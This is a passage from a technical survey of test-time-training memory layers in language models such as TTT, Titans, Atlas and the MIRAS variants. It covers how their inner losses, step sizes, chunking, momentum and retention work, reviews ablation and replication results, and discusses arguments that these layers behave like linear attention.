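However rich the target, the inner loss falls only when the memory's output for the key gets closer to the value, and the layer needs both the key and the value when it writes. The loss doesn't measure whether the memory is useful later. A designer can delay the write so that the target includes slightly more of the text, as Ouyang and colleagues do by taking the target from the next position. The layer can compute that target only after it has processed the next token, so the write helps only later blocks.

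During training, backpropagation in the outer loop can trace a bad prediction to the memory write that caused it. Once the model is finished, no gradient runs from the prediction back to the write, so the memory gets no signal that it stored the wrong thing.

The rest of the network can partly make up for this. A value can contain a forecast of what will be needed later in the text, because outer training favors useful values. After a wrong prediction, the vectors at the next token may also reflect the error, so that a later value carries a correction. But both depend on computations that the outer loop fixed in advance, and the inner loss fits the memory to a bad forecast as strongly as to a good one.

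The projections are also fixed while the model reads. If outer training produced θ_V = (2, 0) in the review example and the model then reads a document in which formality matters, the memory weights will change with every word but record nothing about formality. An earlier layer could avoid this by putting formality in the first entry when it matters, but only if training had already taught it to do so.

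The inner loss doesn't constrain how the memory is read, because the query comes from a third learned matrix, θ_Q, which doesn't appear in that loss. Sun and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the information a token contributes to the memory can differ from the information it needs back. However, inner training fits the memory at the keys, while the layer uses it at the queries. If a matrix memory returns exactly v₁ for k₁ and v₂ for k₂, the query k₁ − k₂ returns v₁ − v₂, which may never have been the target for any token. In a memory with several layers, this linear relation doesn't hold, and the output for a query far from every key depends heavily on the starting weights W₀.

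## Which other parts of the update are fixed and which are learned

The projections are only one part of the update, and the outer loop sets several others. The table below sorts the parts into four classes:

- Fixed: the designer chose the part, and training doesn't change it.
- Learned: the outer loop set it, and it stays frozen when people use the model.
- Per token: a frozen, learned function computes a new number from every token.
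- Rewritten: the inner loop changes it as the model reads, until the reset.

Yaad is one of the MIRAS designs.

| Part | TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP | Titans | Yaad | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss formula | Fixed: squared error | Fixed: squared error | Fixed, with a per-token threshold | Fixed: squared error over a window, with per-token weights |
| Memory shape | Fixed: matrix or two-layer network | Fixed: network of one or more layers | Fixed: two-layer network | Fixed: two-layer network |
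| Optimizer | Fixed: gradient descent | Fixed: gradient descent with momentum | Fixed: gradient descent | Fixed: Muon |
| Chunk size | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Key, value and query projections | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Step size | Per token, up to a fixed maximum | Per token | Per token | Per token |
| Momentum | None | Factor per token, running sum rewritten | None | Factor per token, running sum rewritten |
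| Retention gate | None | Per token | Per token | Per token |
| Starting weights W₀ | Learned | Left open by the formula | Left open by the formula | Learned |
| Memory weights W | Rewritten | Rewritten | Rewritten | Rewritten |

The designer fixes the form of the update rule, and the outer loop learns most of the numbers in it. Some of those numbers change what the rule minimizes.

### Step sizes as weights on the loss

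In a TTT layer, the step size for a token x is

η(x) = η_base σ(θ_lr · x)

Here θ_lr is a learned vector, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues set the maximum step size, η_base, by hand. If θ_lr · x is 3, the layer takes about 95% of the maximum step, and if it is −3, about 5%. One token can therefore be written about twenty times as strongly as another whose error is the same size.

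Because η(x) doesn't depend on the memory weights, it can move inside the gradient:

η(x)∇ℓ(W; x) = ∇[η(x)ℓ(W; x)]

A layer with learned step sizes thus takes steps of size 1 on a weighted loss. The code still contains a plain squared error, but the outer loop learns how much weight to give each token's error and can reduce that weight to almost zero. The weight can't be negative because a sigmoid is always positive, so no token can push the memory away from that token's target.

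### Chunks and stale gradients

Chunks are the blocks of tokens whose gradients the layer computes together. If t′ is the last token of the previous chunk, the weights after token t are

W_t = W_t′ − Σₛ ηₛ∇ℓ(W_t′; xₛ)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the current chunk up to t. Every gradient uses the old weights W_t′. Sun and colleagues describe two channels through which an earlier write can influence a later one. The sum always carries it forward. The gradient, which would correct the later write for what the memory already holds, does so only across chunk boundaries.

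Computing every gradient in a chunk from the memory at the start of that chunk can cause large errors when a text repeats itself. Suppose an empty matrix memory receives the same unit-length key and the same value ten times, and is trained on the half-squared error with a learning rate of 0.5. If the memory is updated after every token, its output for that key reaches 99.9% of the value. If all ten tokens fall in one chunk, each gradient is computed as if the memory were still empty, so each token adds half the value and the output ends up at five times the value.

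TTT layers have some protection against oversized weights because their memory network normalizes its result before adding the input back. The matrix version is f(x) = x + LN(Wx), where LN rescales a vector to a standard size, so oversized weights cannot produce an oversized output.

The learned parts also adapt to the chunk size used in training. *TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) trained a Titans model of 550 million parameters with chunks of 64 tokens and then varied the chunk size at test time. Although smaller chunks give fresher gradients, the model predicted text best at 64. Presumably the outer loop had tuned the step sizes and projections to sums of 64 stale gradients. The paper's own design, which combines a memory that uses large chunks with others that use small ones, needed some retraining before it could use smaller chunks. Retraining one version to go from chunks of eight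 tokens to single tokens took about 5% more computation and lowered perplexity slightly, from 24.10 to 23.99.

Larger chunks do make training much faster. In the same paper, a 150-million-parameter Titans model took 19.5 hours to reach a given training loss with chunks of 8 and 3.7 hours with chunks of 128.

### Momentum and decay in Titans

Titans adds two terms to the gradient step. With η_t for the step size, as before, μ_t for the momentum factor and α_t for the retention gate, the full update is

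S_t = μ_t S_{t−1} − η_t∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

W_t = (1 − α_t)W_{t−1} + S_t

(Behrouz and colleagues write θ_t for the step size and η_t for the momentum factor.) S has the same shape as the memory weights and carries recent updates forward. It is meant to help when a surprising passage produces a large gradient only at its start. The gradient can shrink after a few steps, and without S the memory would then miss what follows. Learned functions of the token compute all three factors, so the model can set μ_t near 0 to drop its momentum when the topic changes, or set α_t near 1 to clear old content.

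Decay adds a second term to the loss. The gradient of (α_t/2)‖W‖² is α_tW, so without momentum a Titans update is one step of size 1 on

η_tℓ(W; x_t) + (α_t/2)‖W‖²

The designer wrote both terms, and the outer loop sets the balance between them for every token.

Even α_t = 1 doesn't fully erase the memory, because the gradient is still computed from the old weights. For example, suppose a matrix memory has a key of length 1, a step size of 0.5, the half-squared error and no momentum. If the old memory returned o for this key, the updated memory returns 0.5(v − o), which still includes −0.5o.

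Momentum can push the memory's output past the target set by the inner loss. Suppose an empty memory should store the number 1 under some key, and all later keys are orthogonal to it. A step of 0.5 brings the output for that key from 0 to 0.5. With no decay and a constant momentum factor of 0.5, the carried-over updates add 0.25, then 0.125 and so on, and the output settles at 1. With a factor of 0.8, it climbs to 2.5, which is further from the target than the initial output of 0. The inner loss doesn't correct this because later tokens produce no error for that key. The outer loop therefore has to learn step sizes and momentum factors that work together.

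Behrouz and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation, in which all tokens in a chunk share the same step size, momentum factor and decay factor. They didn't use it in their experiments, but *Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026) updates the memory this way, once per chunk.

### What Atlas changes

Atlas keeps the squared error, momentum and decay, and makes three changes. In the same notation, its update is

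S_t = μ_t S_{t−1} + ∇ Σᵢ γᵢ‖f(φ(kᵢ)) − vᵢ‖²

W_t = (1 − α_t)W_{t−1} − η_t NS(S_t)

The sum covers the last c tokens, and Behrouz and colleagues call gradient descent on this windowed loss the Omega rule. The designer picks c, and a learned function computes the weights γᵢ, each between 0 and 1. The function recomputes the weights at every step, so a token can have a large weight in one update and almost none in the next. With c = 1 and a weight of 1, the loss is the same as in Titans.

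Momentum and the Omega rule's window both let a token affect several updates. Momentum reuses the token's old gradient even if the memory has since learned its key-value pair. The Omega rule instead recomputes the error from more recent weights, so a pair that the memory already returns correctly adds nothing to the update.

The second change, φ, expands each key (and each query) with products of its entries. For a key (a, b), an expansion up to degree 2 contains 1, a, b, a², ab and b². A key with 64 entries expands to 2,145 entries at degree 2. The longer keys raise the capacity of a matrix memory without adding parameters to the projections, though the memory itself has to grow. The designer chooses the maximum degree, and the outer loop learns a coefficient for each degree, starting from the values that approximate the exponential function in softmax attention.

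NS stands for Newton-Schulz, the central operation of Muon, an existing optimizer for ordinary neural network training. It rescales the matrix of accumulated gradients so that directions with weak gradients move the weights about as much as directions with strong ones. It does this by repeating a short series of matrix multiplications, five times in Atlas.

This fixed choice of optimizer also changes the effect of the loss. For a matrix memory with one token in the window and no momentum, the gradient of the squared error is proportional to ekᵀ, where e is the error and k is the key. If Newton-Schulz ran to convergence, it would rescale both vectors to length 1, and the update would no longer depend on the size of the error. For keys of length 1, this is the same update that plain gradient descent would make if the loss were the unsquared distance ‖Wk − v‖.

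Behrouz and colleagues compared models with 1.3 billion parameters on Wikipedia text. Atlas reached a perplexity of 14.97, against 15.60 for the Titans memory and 18.53 for a Transformer. On tasks that require recalling facts from the context, the Transformer scored 53.6, well ahead of Atlas at 43.7 and Titans at 42.3. Atlas's clearest advantage over Titans was at extreme length, on the BABILong benchmark, which scatters facts through long documents. The two performed similarly up to one million tokens, but at ten million, Titans declined while Atlas stayed above 80% accuracy.

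### Which parts the ablations credit

To measure each component's contribution, Sun and colleagues ran an ablation in models with 125 million parameters. They started from the TTT layer that is equivalent to linear attention and added components one at a time.

| Added component | Set by | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equivalent to linear attention) | | 15.23 | |
| Learned W₀ | Outer loop | 15.27 | +0.04 |
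| Normalization and shortcut in the memory | Designer | 14.05 | −1.22 |
| Chunks of 16 tokens instead of 2,048 | Designer | 12.35 | −1.70 |
| Learned step size | Outer loop | 11.99 | −0.36 |
| Mamba backbone | Designer | 11.09 | −0.90 |

The designer's three changes account for 3.82 of the 4.14 points gained, and the two learned components for 0.32. That split understates the contribution of learning, because the layer in the first row already has learned projections and no row omits them. Learning W₀ made perplexity slightly worse, but the models in the later rows would not train stably without it. The Mamba backbone, the arrangement of layers around the memory, is a designer's choice, but it adds convolutions with learned weights. The split also depends on the order in which the changes were added. Normalization was added while a single chunk covered the whole text, when stale gradients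 accumulate most, and it might have helped less after the switch to small chunks.

For Titans and Atlas, Behrouz and colleagues instead started with the complete memory and removed or replaced parts of it. Accuracy here means accuracy on common-sense reasoning questions.

| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Titans memory, complete | 27.01 | 47.8 |
| Without decay | 29.04 | 45.1 |
| Without momentum | 28.98 | 45.5 |
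| Without convolution | 28.73 | 45.8 |
| Matrix instead of a deep memory | 28.49 | 47.0 |
| Without persistent tokens | 27.63 | 46.4 |
| Atlas, complete | 19.97 | 52.8 |
| Without polynomial features | 22.14 | 50.6 |
| Window of one token | 21.98 | 49.3 |
| Matrix instead of a deep memory | 21.03 | 49.7 |
| Without Muon | 19.65 | 52.6 |

Titans places learned vectors, called persistent tokens, before every input. Decay and momentum matter most in Titans, especially for long texts, where removing decay lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 85.6% and removing momentum lowered it to 87.1%.

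In the Atlas ablation, removing Muon lowered perplexity, although according to the caption every component contributes positively. Removing it also lowered reasoning accuracy, but only by 0.2 points, which is too little to mean much. Muon may still help at ten million tokens, as Behrouz and colleagues believe, but they ran no ablation at that length.

Neither ablation can separate the effect of the hand-specified parts from that of the learned parts. Removing decay from Titans removes both the decay term and the learned function that controls it. Comparing Titans with a version that uses a constant, hand-set decay factor would show how much the learned control adds. Likewise, shrinking the Atlas window to one token removes both the sum over past tokens and the learned weights on them. Behrouz and colleagues attribute the benefit of longer windows mainly to those weights, which let the model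 ignore irrelevant tokens, but testing this would require a long window with equal weights.

Only two of these comparisons, both in Sun and colleagues' table, are between a learned and a fixed version of the same part. Learning W₀ instead of starting from zero raised perplexity by 0.04, and learning the step size lowered it by 0.36. Schnurr and colleagues found that a hand-written correction improved on DeltaNet's learned step sizes when the input tables were longer than those in training, so the gain from learning the step size may not carry over to longer inputs.

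Li and colleagues reimplemented TTT and Titans and trained both in the same setup, with 150 million parameters and chunks of 256 tokens. Average perplexity was 27.62 for TTT and 27.13 for Titans, so everything Titans adds to TTT, including momentum and decay, lowered perplexity by 0.49. Reducing the chunk size in Titans from 256 tokens to 8 lowered it by 2.06.

### Whether the gains from Titans held up

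The Titans paper came out without code. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, tried to rebuild the version called Memory as a Context, which retrieves from the memory and passes the result to attention along with the current chunk. They found several choices underspecified:

- whether the model predicts from all chunks or only the last,
- how to get back to the original chunk length after attaching the retrieved and persistent tokens,
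- whether the block is a shallow encoder or one layer of a deep stack,
- how many attention heads and layers to use, and how to encode positions.

They also objected that the original experiments never isolated the contribution of updating the memory at test time.

The memory helped in their version, though the full model didn't always beat existing ones. When recommending films from a user's history, attention alone scored 0.34 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, and the full model scored 0.44, just short of the 0.45 of BERT4Rec, an established recommender. In forecasting transformer temperatures, the memory without attention had an error of 0.487, slightly below the best baseline's 0.493 but well above the 0.420 in the Titans paper. On filling in masked words in news articles, every model got only 5% to 6% right, so the small differences between them are not very informative. No input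 was longer than 512 tokens, so these experiments didn't test the main claim for Titans, that it performs well on very long texts.

Di Nepi and colleagues blame the shortfalls mainly on chunking, and larger chunks improved their results, whereas Sun and colleagues did better with smaller ones. Both findings can hold because a chunk in Memory as a Context also limits how much text attention can access directly, so a larger chunk gives attention more text to work with. In a layer with no attention, a larger chunk only makes the gradients staler. Titan-Llama has both effects. When Pan and Behrouz enlarged its chunks from 512 to 2,048 tokens, answers to questions about long documents improved, but results on RULER's retrieval tasks were mixed.

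Titans' reported advantage over Transformers has not held up well. In the original paper, the Titans memory with 340 million parameters reached a perplexity of 26.18 on Wikipedia text, against 31.52 for a Transformer. In a later paper by Li and colleagues, including Titans' lead author, the best plain Titans model reached 25.07, while two Transformers of the same size reached 23.58 and 22.39. The later experiments used smaller models and different texts, so both results can be right, but the advantage evidently depends on the setup. *TNT* describes memories of this kind as generally still behind the best Transformers.

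Training the learned parts may be a weak point. *On Memory* (2025) compares memory designs in world models, which predict how an environment will change. Titans memories did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality. One suspected cause is that engineers usually cut short the outer loop's calculation of gradients of gradients, which biases the gradients used to train the projections and gates.

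Di Nepi and colleagues also tested whether the inner loss could improve a model without the outer loop. They froze the Transformer part of a trained model and updated only the memory weights, using the key-value loss, for 50 passes over the data. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place and then slowly declined. They suspect that the memory drifted away from projections that could no longer adapt to it. The result doesn't show that ordinary memory updates are useless, because those happen during one pass over a text rather than 50 passes over a dataset.

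*Titan-Llama* suggests that memories can help even when the original network is frozen. Pan and Behrouz took a trained Llama model with one billion parameters, restricted attention in its first four layers to short segments, and added memories to those layers. The original weights stayed frozen, while the outer loop trained about 17 million new parameters on next-token prediction. Accuracy on questions about long medical records was 14.5% with segmented attention alone and 40.8% with the memories added, compared with 54.3% for the original model with full attention. The inner loss was still squared error, and the keys and values came from attention layers that had never been trained to work with a memory.

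## Replacing squared error with other loss formulas

Of the four choices that describe a layer in MIRAS (memory structure, inner loss, retention gate and algorithm), Behrouz and colleagues vary mainly the inner loss and the retention gate. Retention here covers more than decay. An ordinary gradient step from W_old, for example, leads to the W that minimizes

⟨W − W_old, ∇ℓ(W_old)⟩ + (1/2η)‖W − W_old‖²

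where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The first term rewards moving downhill on the loss, and the second charges for moving away from the old memory. If a designer measures that distance differently, the same loss produces a different update.

Behrouz and colleagues sorted 16 earlier models by these choices. Nine use squared error, including DeltaNet, TTT, Titans and (through the kernel argument) the Transformer. Six use the dot product, including linear attention and Mamba. They list the remaining model, HGRN2, under absolute error, but the update they give for it is a Hebbian write with decay, which belongs with the dot product. *Proteus* (2026) still describes the field in terms of squared error and the dot product.

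### What each formula does with a large error

For a matrix memory with error e = Wk − v, every loss that depends only on e gives a step of the same form:

W_new = W − ηgkᵀ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e. The half-squared error gives g = e, and a different loss changes only g.

The p-norm loss is (1/p)Σ|eᵢ|ᵖ, and its gradient is

gᵢ = sign(eᵢ)|eᵢ|ᵖ⁻¹

Behrouz and colleagues omit the 1/p factor, which a learned step size can absorb. With p = 2, this is the delta rule. With p = 1, the write depends only on the sign of each entry in the error, so a huge error moves the memory no further than a tiny one. With p above 2, large entries dominate the write.

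The Huber loss comes from robust statistics. For a single number a, it is ½a² up to a threshold δ and δ(|a| − ½δ) beyond it, so its slope grows with the error and then stays at δ. Behrouz and colleagues extend it to vectors in three ways:

- Apply it to each entry, which clips every entry of e to between −δ and δ.
- Apply it to the length of e, which shrinks any error longer than δ to length δ and keeps its direction.
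- Use g = e when the length of e is at most δ, and g = δ sign(e) otherwise.

*Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* gets the effect of the first version by clipping the error and writing the result with a dot-product loss, because the Huber update is hard to compute in parallel.

The last loss protects against small shifts in the value. It assumes that the true value may lie anywhere within a distance Δ of v and takes the worst case. The worst shift points directly away from the memory's output, which makes the error longer by Δ, so the loss is ½(‖e‖ + Δ)². Its gradient is

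g = e + Δe/‖e‖

Suppose the error is e = (0.3, −0.4, 1.2), which has length 1.3, and let δ and Δ both be 0.65. The last column of the table shows an outlying token whose error is ten times as large in the same direction.

| Inner loss | g | Length of g | Length for the outlying token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (0.3, −0.4, 1.2) | 1.30 | 13.0 |
| p = 1 | (1, −1, 1) | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| p = 3 | (0.09, −0.16, 1.44) | 1.45 | 145 |
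| Huber, each entry | (0.3, −0.4, 0.65) | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Huber, length | (0.15, −0.2, 0.6) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Huber, switching to signs | (0.65, −0.65, 0.65) | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Shifted values | (0.45, −0.6, 1.8) | 1.95 | 13.65 |

The Huber losses and p = 1 limit how much one outlying token can overwrite. The shifted-value loss doesn't, because it lengthens every write by Δ, which matters most when the error is small. With a step size of 0.5 and a key of length 1, if the memory receives the same key-value pair repeatedly, its output ends up alternating between two points on opposite sides of the value, each Δ/3 away from it.

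In high dimensions, the version that switches to signs makes write strength jump at the threshold. If the value has 64 entries, δ sign(e) has length 8δ, so a token whose error is just over the threshold gets a write about eight times as strong as one just under it. The switch weakens only writes whose error is longer than 8δ.

Limiting the effect of large errors makes sense if they are mostly noise, but a large error can also come from new and important information in the text. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) takes the second view. Its layer writes every token with the delta rule and also keeps a small cache with exact copies of the keys and values that produced the largest writes.

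### Moneta, Yaad and Memora

Behrouz and colleagues built three models from these parts. All three use a two-layer memory with a shortcut connection and normalization, and train it by gradient descent without momentum.

Moneta uses the p-norm loss with p = 3 and an unusual retention rule. It keeps a decaying sum A of past gradient steps and computes the memory weights from it:

W = A / ‖A‖_q^(q−2)

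With q = 2, the divisor is 1 and W equals A. Moneta uses q = 4, so the divisor is the square of A's 4-norm (the fourth root of the sum of its entries' fourth powers). Doubling A quadruples this divisor and therefore halves W.

Yaad uses the Huber loss that switches to signs, with the same kind of decay as Titans.

Memora keeps squared error and changes only the retention. It requires the memory weights to be non-negative with a fixed sum, like probabilities, and measures movement by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Before rescaling to restore the sum, each weight becomes

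w_new = w_old^α · exp(−η × gradient)

The gradient now multiplies a weight instead of adding to it. An α below 1 pulls all the weights towards the same value, which is how Memora forgets.

Moneta and Memora apply their nonlinear retention rules only between chunks to keep training fast. Yaad measures each token's error against the memory at the start of the chunk, so it can treat a token as an outlier even if an earlier token in the same chunk has already supplied its value.

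### A threshold set by training

Yaad uses a learned function to compute its threshold δ_t from each token. The function compresses the token to a short vector (usually 32 or 64 numbers), then expands that vector into a threshold for each channel of the memory. A very high threshold gives plain squared error, and a low one gives writes that depend only on the sign of the error. The designer chose this family of losses, but the function that determines which member applies to each token is trained in the outer loop.

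A learned step size can't replace this threshold, because it scales a token's loss by the same factor whatever the memory contains. The threshold applies to the current error, so the same token can get an ordinary squared-error write when the memory's output is close to the value and a sign write when it is far away.

The formula also limits how the outer loop can train the threshold δ_t. When the error is below the threshold, δ_t doesn't appear in the update, so small changes to it have no effect. When the error is above it, the update for a matrix memory is −η_tδ_t sign(e)kᵀ, so δ_t scales the write. The outer loop therefore gets a gradient for δ_t only from the strength of these writes, not from the choice of which tokens receive them.

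### The ablations

Behrouz and colleagues trained Moneta with p set to 1, 1.5, 2, 2.8, 3, 3.2 and 4, on contexts from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Performance was best at 3 and worst at 4, with no steady trend across the values. Changing q, which sets the retention rule, affected how performance scaled with context length, but changing p hardly did.

The case for the p-norm loss was that squared error is too sensitive to noise, so it is odd that p = 3 performed best. As the table of gradients shows, p = 3 is more sensitive to large errors than squared error is. Behrouz and colleagues still credit the p-norm loss and the retention gates with making Moneta robust to noise, because it did best at finding a passkey in meaningless filler text. At 8,000 tokens, Moneta scored 98.8%, but DeltaNet scored 98.6% with squared error and a matrix memory.

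For Yaad, they removed or replaced one component at a time and reported an average score on language tasks.

| Version of Yaad | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 53.98 |
| Squared error only | 53.04 |
| Sign writes only | 52.86 |
| Threshold that doesn't depend on the token | 52.19 |
| Matrix memory | 51.57 |
| No retention gate | 50.63 |

Replacing squared error with the full Huber loss gained 0.94 points, less than a third of the retention gate's contribution. With a threshold that doesn't depend on the token, the Huber loss did worse than squared error. If these differences are real (the table has one score per version and no measure of chance variation), the benefit comes from the learned threshold, not the Huber formula itself.

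### Whether the new losses beat Titans

Behrouz and colleagues report that all three models outperform every baseline in language modeling. They took the baseline scores from the Titans paper but left out Titans. The table below adds the Titans memory without attention. The Titans perplexities, measured on Wikipedia text, come from the Titans paper for the two smaller sizes and from the Atlas paper for the largest.

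| Model | Inner loss | 340M parameters | 760M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titans memory | Squared error | 26.18 | 20.04 | 15.60 |
| Moneta | p = 3 | 26.19 | 21.18 | 15.52 |
| Yaad | Huber | 26.61 | 20.99 | 15.18 |
| Memora | Squared error | 27.16 | 22.28 | 15.90 |

Titans and Moneta tie at the smallest size, Titans leads by about one point at the middle size, and Yaad leads by 0.4 at the largest. The models rank differently by accuracy at 760 million parameters, where Yaad averaged 52.4%, Moneta 52.1%, Titans 51.6% and Memora 51.5% over the eight tasks in both papers.

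The training setups largely match. At the two smaller sizes, both papers used the FineWeb-Edu dataset, contexts of about 4,000 tokens, and 15 or 30 billion training tokens depending on model size. But the models differ in more than the loss. Titans uses momentum, which the MIRAS models lack, and Moneta and Memora have their own retention rules.

A retrieval test suggests that these other differences matter more than the loss. On the hardest of three needle-in-a-haystack tasks, with 4,000 tokens of text, Titans scored 89.4%, Moneta 70.8%, Memora 70.4% and Yaad 67.4%. Memora uses the same loss as Titans but scored 19 points lower, a gap similar to those for Moneta and Yaad, which use new losses.

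### Changing only the loss

Two studies have compared inner losses with the rest of the model held fixed. *Modular TTT* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with matrix memories on 10 billion tokens each, using the same data, retention gate and 256-token chunks. Han and colleagues used image classifiers with two-layer memories. The table gives next-token loss (lower is better) for the language models and ImageNet accuracy for the classifiers.

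| Inner loss | Language, 160M parameters | Language, 410M | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.038 | 2.795 | 79.2% |
| Dot product | 3.038 | 2.794 | 78.9% |
| Root mean squared error | 3.066 | 2.804 | 78.8% |
| Huber type | | | 78.1% |
| Absolute error | 3.267 | 2.973 | 76.5% |

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison of squared error and dot product with five random seeds. The averages differed by 0.0002 in the smaller model and 0.002 in the larger one, no more than the typical variation between runs with the same loss. Absolute error was clearly worse, with a perplexity about a quarter higher in the smaller model.

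They attribute the weaker results to lost information about the size of the error. Absolute error keeps only the sign of each error, and root mean squared error divides every error in a chunk by a measure of the chunk's overall error. Han and colleagues instead attribute absolute error's results to its weak training signal for the value projection. Root mean squared error helps separate these explanations because it discards the overall size of the errors but still trains the projection. It did only slightly worse than squared error in both studies, which suggests that the weak training signal accounts for most of absolute error's shortfall. This evidence isn't conclusive, because root mean squared error also preserves the relative sizes of errors within a chunk, while absolute error doesn't.

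To stabilize training, Behrouz and colleagues replaced the sign function with a smooth curve. The curve lets some gradient reach the value projection, which may also explain why p = 1 wasn't the worst setting for Moneta.

The tie between squared error and the dot product is surprising, because the dot-product write ignores what the memory already returns. But both studies compared the two losses under conditions that make them behave alike. Han and colleagues computed all the gradients at the starting weights, where squared error can't correct for anything the memory has learned from the current image. Tang and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, split into eight chunks, so squared error could correct for earlier writes only seven times per sequence. Squared error might do better with smaller chunks.

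The result also depends on the step size. Tang and colleagues initialized the learned step sizes at about 0.001. When they started them near 1 instead, the smaller model's next-token loss rose to 3.304 with squared error, compared with 3.054 with the dot product. Testing only the larger steps would have made the dot product look clearly better, but the gap arose because squared-error updates become unstable when the steps are too large. With small initial steps, removing the retention gate raised the next-token loss by 0.16 under either inner loss, far more than switching between the two did.

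*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* proposes a compromise between these two losses. Its update corrects a single number, the dot product of the memory's output with the value, towards a target c:

W_new = W − η(v·Wk − c)vkᵀ

Like the Hebbian rule, it writes along vkᵀ, but it stops once the dot product reaches the target. A write does not affect a stored association if either the keys or the values are orthogonal, whereas the delta rule requires orthogonal keys. The drawback is that when a fact changes and the new value is orthogonal to the old one, the old value stays in memory under the same key.

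Neither matched comparison included p = 3 or a learned threshold. Han and colleagues tested a Huber-type loss with a fixed threshold, and it performed worse than squared error. Yaad also performed worse than squared error when its threshold did not depend on the token.

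## Whether the layer works by minimizing its inner loss

The tie between squared error and the dot product suggests that memory layers may not depend much on how closely their memory fits the values. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues argue that these layers are a learned form of linear attention, and that the usual account, in which the inner loop stores key-value pairs and the query retrieves them, is wrong.

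They tested two architectures, LaCT (large-chunk test-time training) and ViTTT. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaCT, whose language models update a three-matrix memory once per chunk of at least 2,048 tokens. Another version of LaCT takes a few images of a scene and renders it from new camera positions. ViTTT is Han and colleagues' image classifier. All the tested models use the dot product as their inner loss.

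### Four experiments on LaCT and ViTTT

Liu and colleagues increased the number of gradient steps that the memory takes at inference in trained LaCT models. The extra steps lowered the inner loss, but performance on both language modeling and view synthesis got steadily worse. If the layer worked by storing values accurately, more accurate storage should not hurt performance.

But the outer loop had tuned the keys, values and step sizes for the number of steps used in training. The review example showed how a target tuned for one step goes wrong after two, and Liu and colleagues also blame a mismatch between training and use. Han and colleagues instead trained ViTTT models with the extra steps. Accuracy rose from 78.9% with one pass over each image's tokens to 79.1% with two and 79.2% with three, but training diverged with four. *GradMem* (2026), which describes another memory written by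 gradient descent, gives a likely reason for the instability: each added step deepens the calculation of gradients of gradients.

In their most surprising experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch using gradient ascent for every update to the memory weights, so that the inner loss rises. They also trained models that read the memory with the key instead of the query, and neither change had much effect.

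| Model | LaCT, language (perplexity) | LaCT, new views (decibels, higher is better) | ViTTT (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Liu and colleagues take the last row as evidence against retrieval, because a token in ordinary attention would attend mostly to itself if its query equaled its key. This is less of a problem in LaCT. The language model reads from the memory for each chunk before writing that chunk to it, and the view-synthesis model never writes tokens from the views it has to render, so those tokens can't retrieve themselves. A layer that uses a key to look up earlier tokens with similar keys is still doing retrieval, and keys are the kind of input the memory was trained on. The result does count against using a separate query, which Sun and colleagues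 had considered an advantage.

In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues plotted the keys and queries of a trained view-synthesis model and found clearly different distributions. The layer therefore reads its memory at inputs unlike those the memory was trained on. For a memory with hidden layers, this is an objection to the idea of simple look-up, because the inner loss doesn't control the output at those inputs. The difference would mean little in ordinary attention, where adding the same vector to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount and leaves the softmax weights unchanged. They show no matching plot for attention.

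Another weakness of the language results is that window attention may hide damage to the memory. Tang and colleagues compared LaCT models with and without the memory branch, using 512-token windows. At 160 million parameters, next-token loss was 2.777 without the memory and 2.798 with it, and at 930 million it was 2.401 either way. If removing the memory doesn't raise the loss, reversing its updates can hardly raise it much. This may not hold for long texts, since Zhang and colleagues found that larger memories lowered the loss, and by more later in the text.

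View synthesis is a better test because attention there covers one image at a time, so all information about the input images has to reach the new view through the memory. Gradient ascent worked there and in ViTTT, which has no attention layers.

### One gradient step as linear attention

Theorem 5.1 in Liu and colleagues' paper covers memories whose last layer is linear and has no bias. Such a memory computes f(x) = Wφ(x), where W is the last layer's weight matrix and φ is all the layers before it. The weights in φ are also memory weights, so φ changes as the model processes its input.

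For one token with key k, g denotes the gradient of the inner loss with respect to the memory's output f(k). The proof has four steps.

1. The output is W times the hidden vector φ(k), so the gradient for W is gφ(k)ᵀ.
2. A gradient step gives W_new = W − ηgφ(k)ᵀ.
3. The same step changes the weights inside φ, which becomes φ_new.
4. Reading with a query q gives o = W_new φ_new(q) = (W − ηgφ(k)ᵀ)φ_new(q).

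The rest is renaming. With S₀ = W, k′ = φ(k), q′ = φ_new(q) and v′ = −ηg, the output is

o = (S₀ + v′k′ᵀ)q′

This is the formula for linear attention with a starting state S₀. (Liu and colleagues use row vectors and write it as q′(S₀ + k′ᵀv′).) Theorem 5.2 repeats the step for every token up to t:

oₜ = (W₀ + Σₛ v′ₛk′ₛᵀ)q′ₜ

Theorem 5.3 adds momentum, which multiplies each v′ₛ by a number that grows as later updates carry the old gradient forward.

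The algebra is right, but it applies to much more than memory layers. Ordinary gradient descent on a network with a linear last layer also makes that layer equal to its starting weights plus a sum of outer products, one for each example at each step, and such training is still understood to minimize a loss. How much we can learn from the formula therefore depends on what k′, q′ and v′ contain.

In ordinary linear attention, a layer computes each key, query and value from its input alone. In the theorem, k′ and q′ also depend on the earlier updates to φ, so the "attention" uses feature maps that change with the context. The original LaCT layer therefore can't compute them all in advance and has to process its chunks in order.

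### What the loss contributes

The inner loss enters the formula only through g. That gradient sets v′ directly, and backpropagation carries it into φ. For the two common losses,

- dot product: v′ = ηv
- half-squared error: v′ = η(v − f(k))

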